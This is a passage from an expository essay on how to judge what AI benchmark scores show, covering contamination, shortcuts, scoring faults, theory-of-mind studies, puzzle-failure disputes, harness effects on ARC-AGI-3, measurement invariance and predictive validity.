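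Pfungst then put large blinders on the horse. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort doesn't explain the failures. His cue to stop tapping was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unintentionally when he reached the right number.

An earlier pair of blinders had been too small to reliably block Hans's view of the questioner. In 39 of 108 trials, Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted such trials as unseen. By that count, Hans was right about half the time without seeing the questioner, which would have seemed to rule out a visual cue. Hans did have an unusual ability to notice tiny movements.

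### Comparing explanations of a score

"S scored 92%, so it reasons" has the same form as "Hans tapped the right number, so he can add". A high score favours reasoning over a rival explanation only if the score is more likely when S reasons than when the rival is true:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(score | reasoning) / P(score | rival)

Suppose S would have an 80% chance of scoring above 90% if it reasons, and the same chance if it has memorised the answers. The ratio of these chances is 1, so a score above 90% doesn't favour either explanation. On puzzles written after S's training, the chances might be 70% if it reasons and 2% if it relies on memory. A score above 90% would then multiply the odds in favour of reasoning by 35.

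Sühr and colleagues borrow the psychologist Paul Meehl's phrase that a test should put a theory in "grave danger". Their example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image a neural network supposedly relied on. The maps looked convincing until researchers made them for networks with random weights and got similar pictures.

Three rival explanations for a high score are common in AI testing. Contamination means that the items or their answers were in S's training data. A shortcut is a clue that lets S answer correctly without the ability the item is meant to require, so it is a source of construct-irrelevant variance. A scoring fault gives S marks that its answers don't merit.

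| Rival explanation | How to test it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Write new items, or change the names and numbers in old ones | The new items may be harder or easier than the old ones |
| Shortcut | Add control questions with a different right answer, alter the rules, or ask S to state its rule | The change may add a new difficulty, or S may not have used the rule it states |
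| Scoring fault | Check the key against independent answers, and mark some responses by hand | The checkers may share the writers' mistakes |

Scoring faults are sometimes easy to find. One benchmark that Ying and colleagues examined labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people who rated it from 0 to 100 gave it an average of 69, on the supportive side.

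### New items and changed numbers

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new school mathematics problems in the style of the benchmark GSM8K. Some model families did clearly worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops in score. Contamination therefore explained part of some models' scores, but not the general progress on such problems.

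GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple published the same year, turned GSM8K problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Models' scores differed between versions of the same problems, and generally fell when only the numbers changed. Scores fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark, such as that some of the fruit in a counting problem was smaller than average. Adding a remark tests more than memory, because a model also has to recognise that the remark doesn't matter.

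Newer models handle at least some changes of this type much better. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon had a family score of 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks. That score would be hard to get by recalling one version of each problem, because it also required correct answers to the variants. But the exam used different problems from GSM-Symbolic, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't measure how much models have improved.

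Results on abstract puzzles are less encouraging. Each puzzle in ConceptARC, a set like Chollet's, centres on a concept such as "inside and outside". The solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles have been public since 2023, so Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a program that generates new ones and checked 1,600 of them by hand. Eight open-weight models averaged 54% on the old puzzles and 31% on the new ones.

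Contamination may account for some of that gap, but Mondorf and colleagues can't say how much, because the new puzzles may also be harder. For example, the old counting puzzles typically ask for the count as a separate bar, while the new ones ask for coloured stripes on top of the original grid. Testing people on both sets would help separate the two explanations. The models ranked in a similar order on both sets, so even if the old scores were too high, they were still useful for comparing these models.

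The new puzzles have ten test grids each, which makes lucky or partial solutions easier to spot. The best of the eight models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. A solver who knew the rule but made a mistake on one grid in 20 would complete all ten about 60% of the time, so 23% suggests that the model often had only part of the rule. Faulty puzzles are unlikely to be the main reason, because in 69% of the puzzles at least one model solved each of the ten grids.

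Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network, VARC, directly on examples of each puzzle. It got 18% of the test grids right with three examples per puzzle and 77% with 24. The second score was higher than that of any of the language models, which saw only three examples. Few people would say that VARC reasons better than the language models. It had more practice on each rule, which can also raise a score.

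### Right answers from unintended rules

Testing a model on new puzzles won't reveal a shortcut that also works on those puzzles. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models to state their rule for each ConceptARC puzzle as well as produce the grid. They sorted the rules into three groups: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples without capturing it, and those that didn't fit the examples.

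In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. The models received each colour as a number. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the least frequent numbers in the grid, put them in ascending order and chose the second. This gave the right answer only because of which numbers happened to stand for the colours. In another puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size and then by colour number and removed the first two, which fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

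OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the 480 tasks when it received them as text and could run its own code. People working from pictures solved 73%. By the usual standard, o3 matched people, but about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

The difference between o3 and people is less certain than it appears. Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about another 19% of people's correct answers, because the rule was missing or unclear. If all of those answers had relied on unintended or wrong rules, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is an extreme assumption, but the true figure could easily be well above 7%. People might also have used more number-based rules if they had seen numbers instead of pictures, but nobody has tested this.

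The rule a model states, like a chain of thought, may not be how it found its answer. However, the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues checked. The rules also varied between runs. When each model attempted 48 test cases three times, its rule stayed in the same group on all three attempts for only a little over half the cases.

Finding a pattern in numbers that fits every example is a type of induction, and nothing in the models' input showed that the numbers were arbitrary, so an unintended rule doesn't show that o3 can't reason. But such a rule is evidence against the claim that o3 solved the puzzles with the concepts people use. A rule about the numbers may also fail if a tester gives every colour a different number, while a rule about objects will still work. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues suggest that models rely too heavily on the standard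 numbering in two of Chollet's own ARC benchmarks.

### Theory of mind: from nine in ten to one in five

Researchers have applied nearly all of these checks to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. Psychologists often test it in children with a story about a false belief. In one version, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. A child who understands that John has a false belief will say that he will look for it in the basket.

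In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several models 40 such tasks. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, and a later version solved 70%. GPT-3.5 solved 90%, according to Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?* Contamination was an obvious worry because textbooks and papers are full of these stories. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the study's hypothesis wrote the tasks by hand to prevent models from relying on memory.

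New wording doesn't rule out a shortcut, though. A model could have learned that in stories about moved objects, the right answer is the object's original location. A control story can test for this by keeping the move but removing the false belief. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) gives an example from Shapira and colleagues' *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023). Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while Natalie is still in the room. A model that relies on the shortcut will say that Natalie looks in box A, although she saw the move. Shapira and colleagues concluded that models relied on shallow rules of thumb rather than a robust ability.

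Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made eight small changes to two of Kosinski's stories: the one about the cat, and one in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 had passed both original stories but failed all eight altered versions.

| Story | Change | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | 95% |
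| Popcorn | Sam can't read | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend Sam believes has told her what is inside | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat | The containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to tell him about the move | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

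These probabilities come from one way of asking about the character's belief. When Ullman instead asked GPT-3.5 to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, it correctly favoured popcorn for the transparent bag. An earlier draft of his paper had reported that it favoured chocolate, apparently because he had typed an extra space before a sentence, which changed the model's answer.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine answers 100 simple multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a table, so its 99% score doesn't measure how well it can multiply. Likewise, one failure on a trivially changed version of a familiar story can undermine the evidence from many successes on the original.

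That argument requires the changes to be trivial for anyone who has the ability, and some may not be. The story in which Mark phones John still ends by saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which seems to contradict the phone call. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave alterations of this type to 757 people and to GPT models. The models did badly, as Ullman had found, but people also failed half of the alterations, and nobody would conclude that those people can't understand beliefs. Ullman's results are still good evidence that GPT-3.5's success on the original stories depended partly on their familiar form, but they don't show that it had no ability to track beliefs.

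The failures may also have little to do with beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find where models went wrong. Their results suggest that models often missed the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model that misses this inference could follow a character's beliefs correctly and still give the wrong answer.

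Kosinski's final paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), added the missing controls. Each of the 40 tasks had a false-belief story, three closely matched stories without a false belief, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it got all eight stories right. Two GPT-3.5 models solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children did in earlier studies.

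Some of the fall from 90% to 20% comes from the stricter scoring, which required correct answers to all eight stories. A model that answered 90% of individual stories correctly, with independent errors, would get all eight right 43% of the time. On the same assumption, GPT-3.5's score of 20% corresponds to about 82% of individual stories, and GPT-4's 75% to between 96% and 97%. GPT-3.5 was therefore worse than its first score suggested, but perhaps not as bad as 20% sounds. GPT-4 passed most of the controls that had lowered GPT-3.5's score.

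### A perfect score on the wrong question

Strachan and colleagues also gave people and three models a wider set of tests, with newly written items alongside the published ones. Both the models and the people scored close to perfect on the false-belief tests, including the new items. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and stories about misleading remarks.

LLaMA2-70B was the weakest model overall and beat people only on a test about faux pas. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. LLaMA2-70B got full marks in all but one of its 15 runs. But the right answer to the key question was "no" in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%.

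The researchers wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker's remark suggested that they didn't know, that they did, or neither. People and GPT-4 changed their answers to suit each version. LLaMA2-70B's perfect score, however, was a product of the test's design. The model showed no clear difference between the version in which the speaker seemed to know and the neutral one. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including the neutral versions, where people did so only 19% of the time.

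The new items also show why testers need scores from people as well as from models. On the hints test, LLaMA2-70B did better on the new items than on the published ones, the reverse of what contamination would produce. People also found the new items easier, which probably explains the model's higher score. Without the human scores, a tester who saw a model do equally well on old and new items might miss contamination because the new items were easier.

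Passing several tests of false belief still wouldn't establish theory of mind in general. On *ToMBench* (2024), a broader collection of tasks, a version of GPT-4 beat people on false beliefs but scored 75.3% overall, compared with 86.1% for people. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, propose testing models the way researchers test animals, by ruling out simpler explanations one at a time and building a case from several types of evidence. They think Kosinski's controls were a good start but want tests of other explanations, such as learned associations.

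The models in these studies date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Testing current models would require new alterations to the stories, because Ullman's have been public since 2023 and may have been in the training data of a new model that passes them. Testers would have to try the new alterations on people first.

### Problems nobody had solved

Contamination is much easier to rule out when nobody has solved the problem before. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth external force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026).

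None of the three rival explanations fits this result well. The agents can't have recalled a published proof, because there wasn't one. A computer checked the proof, so a scoring fault is unlikely, provided that the statement it checked is the one mathematicians meant. Shortcuts are also less of a concern than in a multiple-choice test, where a model can choose the right option for a bad reason. An unexpected route to the conclusion is still a proof if every step is valid.

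The result is therefore strong evidence that an AI system can produce valid reasoning that goes beyond anything in its training data. Such reasoning meets the definition of reasoning by novelty, at least in mathematics. The result also refutes the general claim that language models can only repeat answers they have seen.

It is weaker evidence about any single agent. If all the agents ran the whole time, they used 880,000 hours between them, or about 100 years of running time for one agent. Suppose each had worked independently, with one chance in 10,000 of finding the proof. At least one would have succeeded with probability

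1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

Guessing can't explain the result, since random text has almost no chance of being a proof of this kind. But a group of agents working separately can succeed even if each one would nearly always fail. If the agents worked together instead, the ability belongs to the whole system, including the software that divided up the work. A buyer who runs one copy of the model once would be using a different system.

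The human contribution is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents deserve less credit for choosing the method, because unpublished ideas could help a system in the same way that contamination helps it on a benchmark. The agents would still have had to turn the method into a complete proof, which nobody had published.

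In November 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that infinite speeds can occur even without an outside force. Terence Tao's "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026) describes their work, which relied heavily on AI. This proof is also new and has a version that a computer can check, but it is evidence of what two expert mathematicians can do with AI. Finding out how much the AI contributed would require either a record of who suggested each main idea or a test of the AI alone on the same problem.

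Neither proof shows how often the system succeeds. A company can publish a remarkable proof whether it solved the only open problem it tried or just one of 100. Readers need to know how many problems the system attempted and how it did on the others. A system that depends on a proof checker may also do much worse at legal advice or household planning, where no program can reliably pick out the right answer.

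## Low scores, and tests that treat people and machines differently

If S had scored 60% on its puzzles instead of 92%, its makers would have to ask whether it could have the ability and still fail the puzzles. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, the knowledge or capacity a person or system has, from performance, what they do when tested. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by a slip of the tongue still knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they never learned the language lacks the knowledge.

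### Infants, chimpanzees and image classifiers

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should give machines the same benefit of the doubt that psychologists give infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But in a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating unsupported than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, and may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

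A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might be only because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the capacity for language.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer, each based on research into image recognition:

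- Limit the machine as people are limited. Changes too small for people to see can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. Researchers designed changes that would fool programs even through a simulated human retina, and these changes also made people see a dog when the picture appeared briefly.
- Limit people as the machine is limited. Some programs labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they had to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
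- Adapt the task to each. People can recognise an object from a small fragment of a picture but suddenly fail if the fragment shrinks slightly, whereas programs' accuracy fell gradually. Researchers had chosen those fragments by testing people. When they chose fragments by testing programs, the programs' accuracy also dropped suddenly.

Even after these checks, several image-recognition networks could not learn to tell whether two simple shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Firestone took this as a deep difference between people and those networks, though he noted that other researchers had found an inefficient, brute-force solution. Funke, Borowski and colleagues later concluded in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021) that feedback connections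 might not be necessary for such tasks, contrary to earlier suggestions. Even a carefully checked failure is therefore evidence about the networks and training that researchers tried, not about every network of the same general type.

Critics can also compare machines with people at their best. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses "anthropofabulation" for this habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Firestone points out that a small child would probably do badly on Brain-Score, which measures how closely a system resembles the human brain, even though the child has a human brain.

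### Whether a model is trying

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) turns the distinction into a definition. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". Background conditions include the prompt and the method of choosing each word. Under this definition, a model can fail with one prompt and still have the capability.

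Here, a model is "trying" to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. This doesn't require a mind. One way to check is to change the question. If a model is trying to add 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "what is 23 + 34?" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt instead tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, its answer to 23 + 34 will be right but won't change when the numbers do, so it is no evidence that the model can add.

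The tester runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts and scores the rest. Suppose S gets 300 of its 500 puzzles right, but 150 of its 200 wrong answers are the same stock refusal, which it repeats however the puzzle changes. Discarding those leaves 300 right out of 350, or 86%. That figure would be too high if S refused mainly the hard puzzles. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about a whole domain if a model attempts only a narrow range of questions in it.

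Their definition has trouble with a model that can't try. Suppose a company trains a model so thoroughly that no prompt can get it to write hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin concede the problem, which philosophers had already raised about human abilities. They suggest requiring that an action that would lead to success be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a reasonable probability of producing it. A tester would then have to decide what probability is reasonable.

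### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a study that many readers took as proof that language models can't reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third. Only one disk can move at a time, and no disk can rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves.
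- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a line have to swap sides by sliding or jumping.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and their agents cross in a small boat. No actor can be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a stated pattern.

The models included DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. A program checked every move. For each puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limits. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise to planning tasks.

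A steep fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model's ability breaks down at a certain size. Suppose a solver has a 1% chance of a mistake on every move of the Tower of Hanoi, however many disks there are:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This solver is equally good at every move, yet its accuracy on the whole puzzle collapses at about eight disks. A person with the same error rate would do no better. But a constant error rate can't explain everything in the study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10 disks, and it isn't clear why a longer puzzle should cause earlier errors.

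### Long answers and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen credits mostly to Claude Opus, makes two main objections. The first is that the longest answers could not fit within the limit set for the models. A move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so a full solution for *n* disks takes about 10 × (2^*n* − 1) tokens. Thirteen disks would need about 82,000, more than the 64,000 that the Apple researchers allowed. But most models failed by nine disks, which need only about 5,000.

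Lawsen acknowledged this and argued that the models were choosing to stop early. In someone else's replication, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". By Harding and Sharadin's standard, such an answer is not an attempt at the full solution. But Lawsen doesn't report how many of the original failures were like this.

Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a few trials. This shows that the models could produce the method, but the program is a common textbook exercise, so they may have memorized it. The original test also measured whether models could carry out thousands of moves without a mistake, which writing the program doesn't require.

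In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the length of the answers explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of it worked together, they had trouble with as few as four disks, often moving disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule. Length therefore does not fully explain the failures, at least for this model.

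Lawsen's second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With three seats in the boat, at most five pairs can cross, but the Apple researchers included puzzles with six or more. A model that correctly identified such a puzzle as impossible would have scored zero.

Those scores should be thrown out, but neither objection explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the puzzle with three pairs and a two-seat boat, which can be solved in 11 moves. Three pairs and a boat have only 2⁷ = 128 possible arrangements by the formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), and many of those break the rules. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may rarely have seen larger versions of this puzzle in training. If so, the failure is evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on familiar examples, and it counts against the claim that the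 model can reason, when reasoning is defined by novelty.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept only the solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with two seats, and with four seats it reliably got 100 pairs across. Four seats make the puzzle simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time without breaking a rule. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, all following the same pattern. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where that pattern doesn't work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and someone who saw only the 100-pair result could overestimate the model as easily as critics had underestimated others.

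These models date from the first half of 2025, so their limits are a poor guide to those of current models. The 2026 proofs described earlier required long chains of valid steps, which makes it hard to argue that the eight-disk failures revealed a fundamental limit on systems built from language models. Rerunning the original puzzles would not settle how well current models plan, because the puzzles, their solutions and the dispute have been public since 2025.

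### ARC-AGI-3 with two test setups

A model's score can also depend heavily on the software around it. The ARC Prize Foundation's "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026) reports that frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, when it was released that month. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

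Changing the setup added almost 30 percentage points to Astra's score, and could also change which model looks best. Mowshowitz's "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Astra's 100% came from the changed setup, so comparing the two scores would compare setups as well as models.

Harding and Sharadin would allow an adapted setup. They think a fair comparison of capabilities should give each model the conditions under which it does best, as long as those conditions don't do the task for it. Burnell and colleagues prefer to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that the intelligence people attribute to a model then depends on its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

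The fairer figure to compare with people's scores depends on what the adapted setup supplied. People could already see the screen and remember their last few moves. If the setup only gave Astra equivalents of these abilities, 100% is the fairer figure for what it can do. If the setup included advice about how such games work, it supplied part of what the test was meant to measure, and 70.3% is fairer. The standard figure is also more useful to a buyer who will use the model without special software.

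Neither figure is directly comparable with the human results described earlier, which count the games people won. A system's score also depends on how efficiently it plays, so 70.3% doesn't mean Astra won 70.3% of its games. To compare Astra with a typical person, the foundation would have to score individual people by the same formula.

The rise from under 1% also has more than one possible cause. The models improved, but the setup may have changed too, and so may the scoring, since the foundation changed its human standard for efficiency at some point. Running a model from March on both of November's setups would help separate these causes. If it scored 40% on the adapted setup, its original score would have greatly understated what it could do.

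### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a precise condition for a test that treats two groups alike. A test has measurement invariance if, among test-takers of equal ability, the chance of success on each item doesn't depend on their group:

P(right | θ, *g*) = P(right | θ)

Here θ is ability and *g* is the group, such as people or language models. Sühr and colleagues use William Meredith's 1993 definition, which extends the condition from right answers to the whole distribution of scores.

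This item could break the condition for models:

> Everyone whose name has exactly two r's has a key. Does Harriet have a key?

The deduction is trivial. A person can see the letters, but a language model receives the text as tokens, each of which may contain several letters. Burnell and colleagues cite systems' difficulties with spelling as a sign that tokenization loses information. Suppose the item has a difficulty of 0 for people and 1 for models on the scale introduced earlier. A person with an ability of 1 would then have a 73% chance of answering correctly, while a model with the same ability would have a 50% chance.

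Another item could break the condition for people:

> The rat that the cat that the dog chased caught was grey. Did the dog catch the rat?

The answer is no, because the cat caught it. The grammar is ordinary, but a person has to hold three animals in mind while waiting for the verbs, and people's working memory is limited. This may be easier for a model than for an equally able person.

Testers can look for such items by giving the test to many people and many models and comparing how difficult each item is for the two groups. Sühr and colleagues write the score on item *i* as

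*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the item reflects it, αᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is random error. If λᵢ is the same for both groups but αᵢ is not, the item reflects the trait equally strongly in both, but the gap between their average scores may come from the constants. This is the problem of two people who weigh themselves on different scales.

The method can miss a bias that affects every item equally. If a confusing answer format made all 500 puzzles harder for models by the same amount, the results would look the same as if the models had less ability. Testers can only distinguish the two with evidence from outside the main items, such as the format items in the deduction test described earlier.

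### Whether to stop giving AI systems human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop tests specifically for it. A psychological test's items may not reflect the trait in the same way outside the population the test was designed for, and the trait itself may not exist there.

Their clearest example is a personality test scored from 1 to 5, on which people's average scores for the five main traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one sample. Such tests score some items in reverse, so that agreement lowers the total. If half the items are reversed, a model that answers "4" to everything scores 4 on one half and 2 on the other. Its average is 3, which is within the range of those human averages.

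This example applies less to reasoning tests because their items have right answers. A model that always gave the same answer would usually do badly, and a correct solution to a new problem is an achievement whether a person or a machine produces it. But the general argument still applies to what people infer from the score. "S got more questions right than 80% of candidates" requires only that S and the candidates took the same exam under comparable conditions. "S reasons better than 80% of candidates" also requires the exam to measure reasoning in both S and the candidates.

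Burnell and colleagues defend human comparisons because human abilities are the reference point for general intelligence. They expect that a system with a significant weakness in any of their ten faculties would fail at some real tasks that most people can do, though they acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate these links. Ying and colleagues add that human responses are the appropriate standard in subjective matters such as humour, which may have no single correct answer, but they think copying human errors could be counterproductive in mathematics.

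Tests designed for AI would help people compare models and predict their behaviour. They would not show whether S is at human level unless people took them too, and testers would then have to check for measurement invariance again. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing people and models on human tests can be valuable. The better conclusion from their argument is that testers should keep using human tests to compare performance, but require evidence of invariance before comparing traits. That requirement applies to low scores too, because failing a human test is no evidence that a model can't reason if the test doesn't measure reasoning in models.

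The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias in judgments about language models. One is to assume that a failure shows a lack of competence, ignoring other demands of the task that may have caused it. The other is to deny a model's competence because it succeeds by a method that people don't use. They suggest starting with tests from human psychology and revising them as researchers learn more about how models work.

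A developer could misuse the first point by blaming every failure on some incidental demand of the test. If the developer is right, the model should succeed once the tester removes that demand. Infants did succeed when the puppet show no longer required them to control their hands. But Gemini 2.5 Pro still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when testers asked for shorter answers.

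### What a failure has to rule out

Before counting a failure against an ability, a tester should check that:

- the item has a right answer, and the scoring rule accepts it
- the system could take in the question and had room to give the answer
- the system attempted the task, and didn't refuse or stop early
- the failure didn't come from some other skill the item requires, such as spelling
- the failure recurs on repeated attempts and with other reasonable instructions
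- people who have the ability pass the item under comparable conditions.

No tester can try every possible prompt and tool, so a failure never completely rules out an ability. But a failure that persists after many reasonable changes to the prompt and tools is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than a single low score. Harding and Sharadin also suggest giving the model a small amount of extra training on the task. If it then succeeds, it probably had the ability already.

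Suppose S scores 60% on its puzzles, and about the same with clearer instructions, more room to write and five attempts at each puzzle. It passes control items on vocabulary and format, and people do well on the same puzzles. Its makers could report that S is unreliable at puzzles of this type under every setup they tried, and list the setups. If S's score rose to 90% when they let it write out its steps, they should report both scores, because a buyer whose product allows only one-word answers will get the lower one.

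## Whether a score predicts performance outside the test

A bank that wants S to check loan files needs to know how well S will do on those files, and may not care whether S's puzzles measure reasoning. Predicting that performance from S's puzzle score is the extrapolation link in Kane's chain. Testers check this link by comparing scores with results outside the test.

### Criterion, predictive and ecological validity

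Criterion validity is how closely a test's scores are related to a chosen outcome, called the criterion. The criterion can be an outcome the user cares about, such as the share of loan files S handles without a mistake. Criterion validity is called predictive validity when the scores are collected before the outcome. Ecological validity is how closely the test's tasks and conditions resemble those in which people will use the system. Tidy puzzles have little ecological validity for work on loan files, which may have missing pages and contradictory figures.

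A measure can predict an outcome without measuring the construct it is named for. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes in loan files, so a bank could predict a model's error rate from its release date, even though the date doesn't measure reasoning. Conversely, a perfect measure of deduction would predict the error rate badly if most mistakes came from misreading scanned tables.

A test also predicts less well within a narrow group. Let *r* be the correlation between scores and the bank's results in a mixed group of models, and let *u* be the spread of scores in the narrow group divided by the spread in the mixed group. If the relation is linear and the scatter around it stays the same, the correlation in the narrow group is

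*r*_narrow = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

In the earlier example, true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points among all models and 1.5 among the leading models, so *u* is 0.15. A correlation of 0.8 across all models would fall to about 0.2 among the leading models. The benchmark would barely help the bank choose among them.

Most benchmarks also differ from ordinary work by testing the model alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, cite a study in which improving an AI system's accuracy could make a human–AI team perform worse, because people found the more complex system harder to predict. They recommend keeping cheap tests of models alone for basic screening and running trials with real participants before deployment. The bank could follow this advice by measuring the errors its staff make with and without S.

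Studies of benchmarks often include no measure of performance outside the tests. Zhu, for example, used scores on some benchmarks to predict scores on another. Zhu also describes a 2026 study in which Wan and colleagues built benchmarks around particular occupations. In most comparisons, these benchmarks predicted scores on GDPval, a set of professional tasks, at least as well as general benchmarks did. But GDPval is itself a test, and the study covered only ten models.

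### Epoch AI's own work as a criterion

Epoch AI came closer to an outside criterion by testing models on its own staff's work. The October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to a model.

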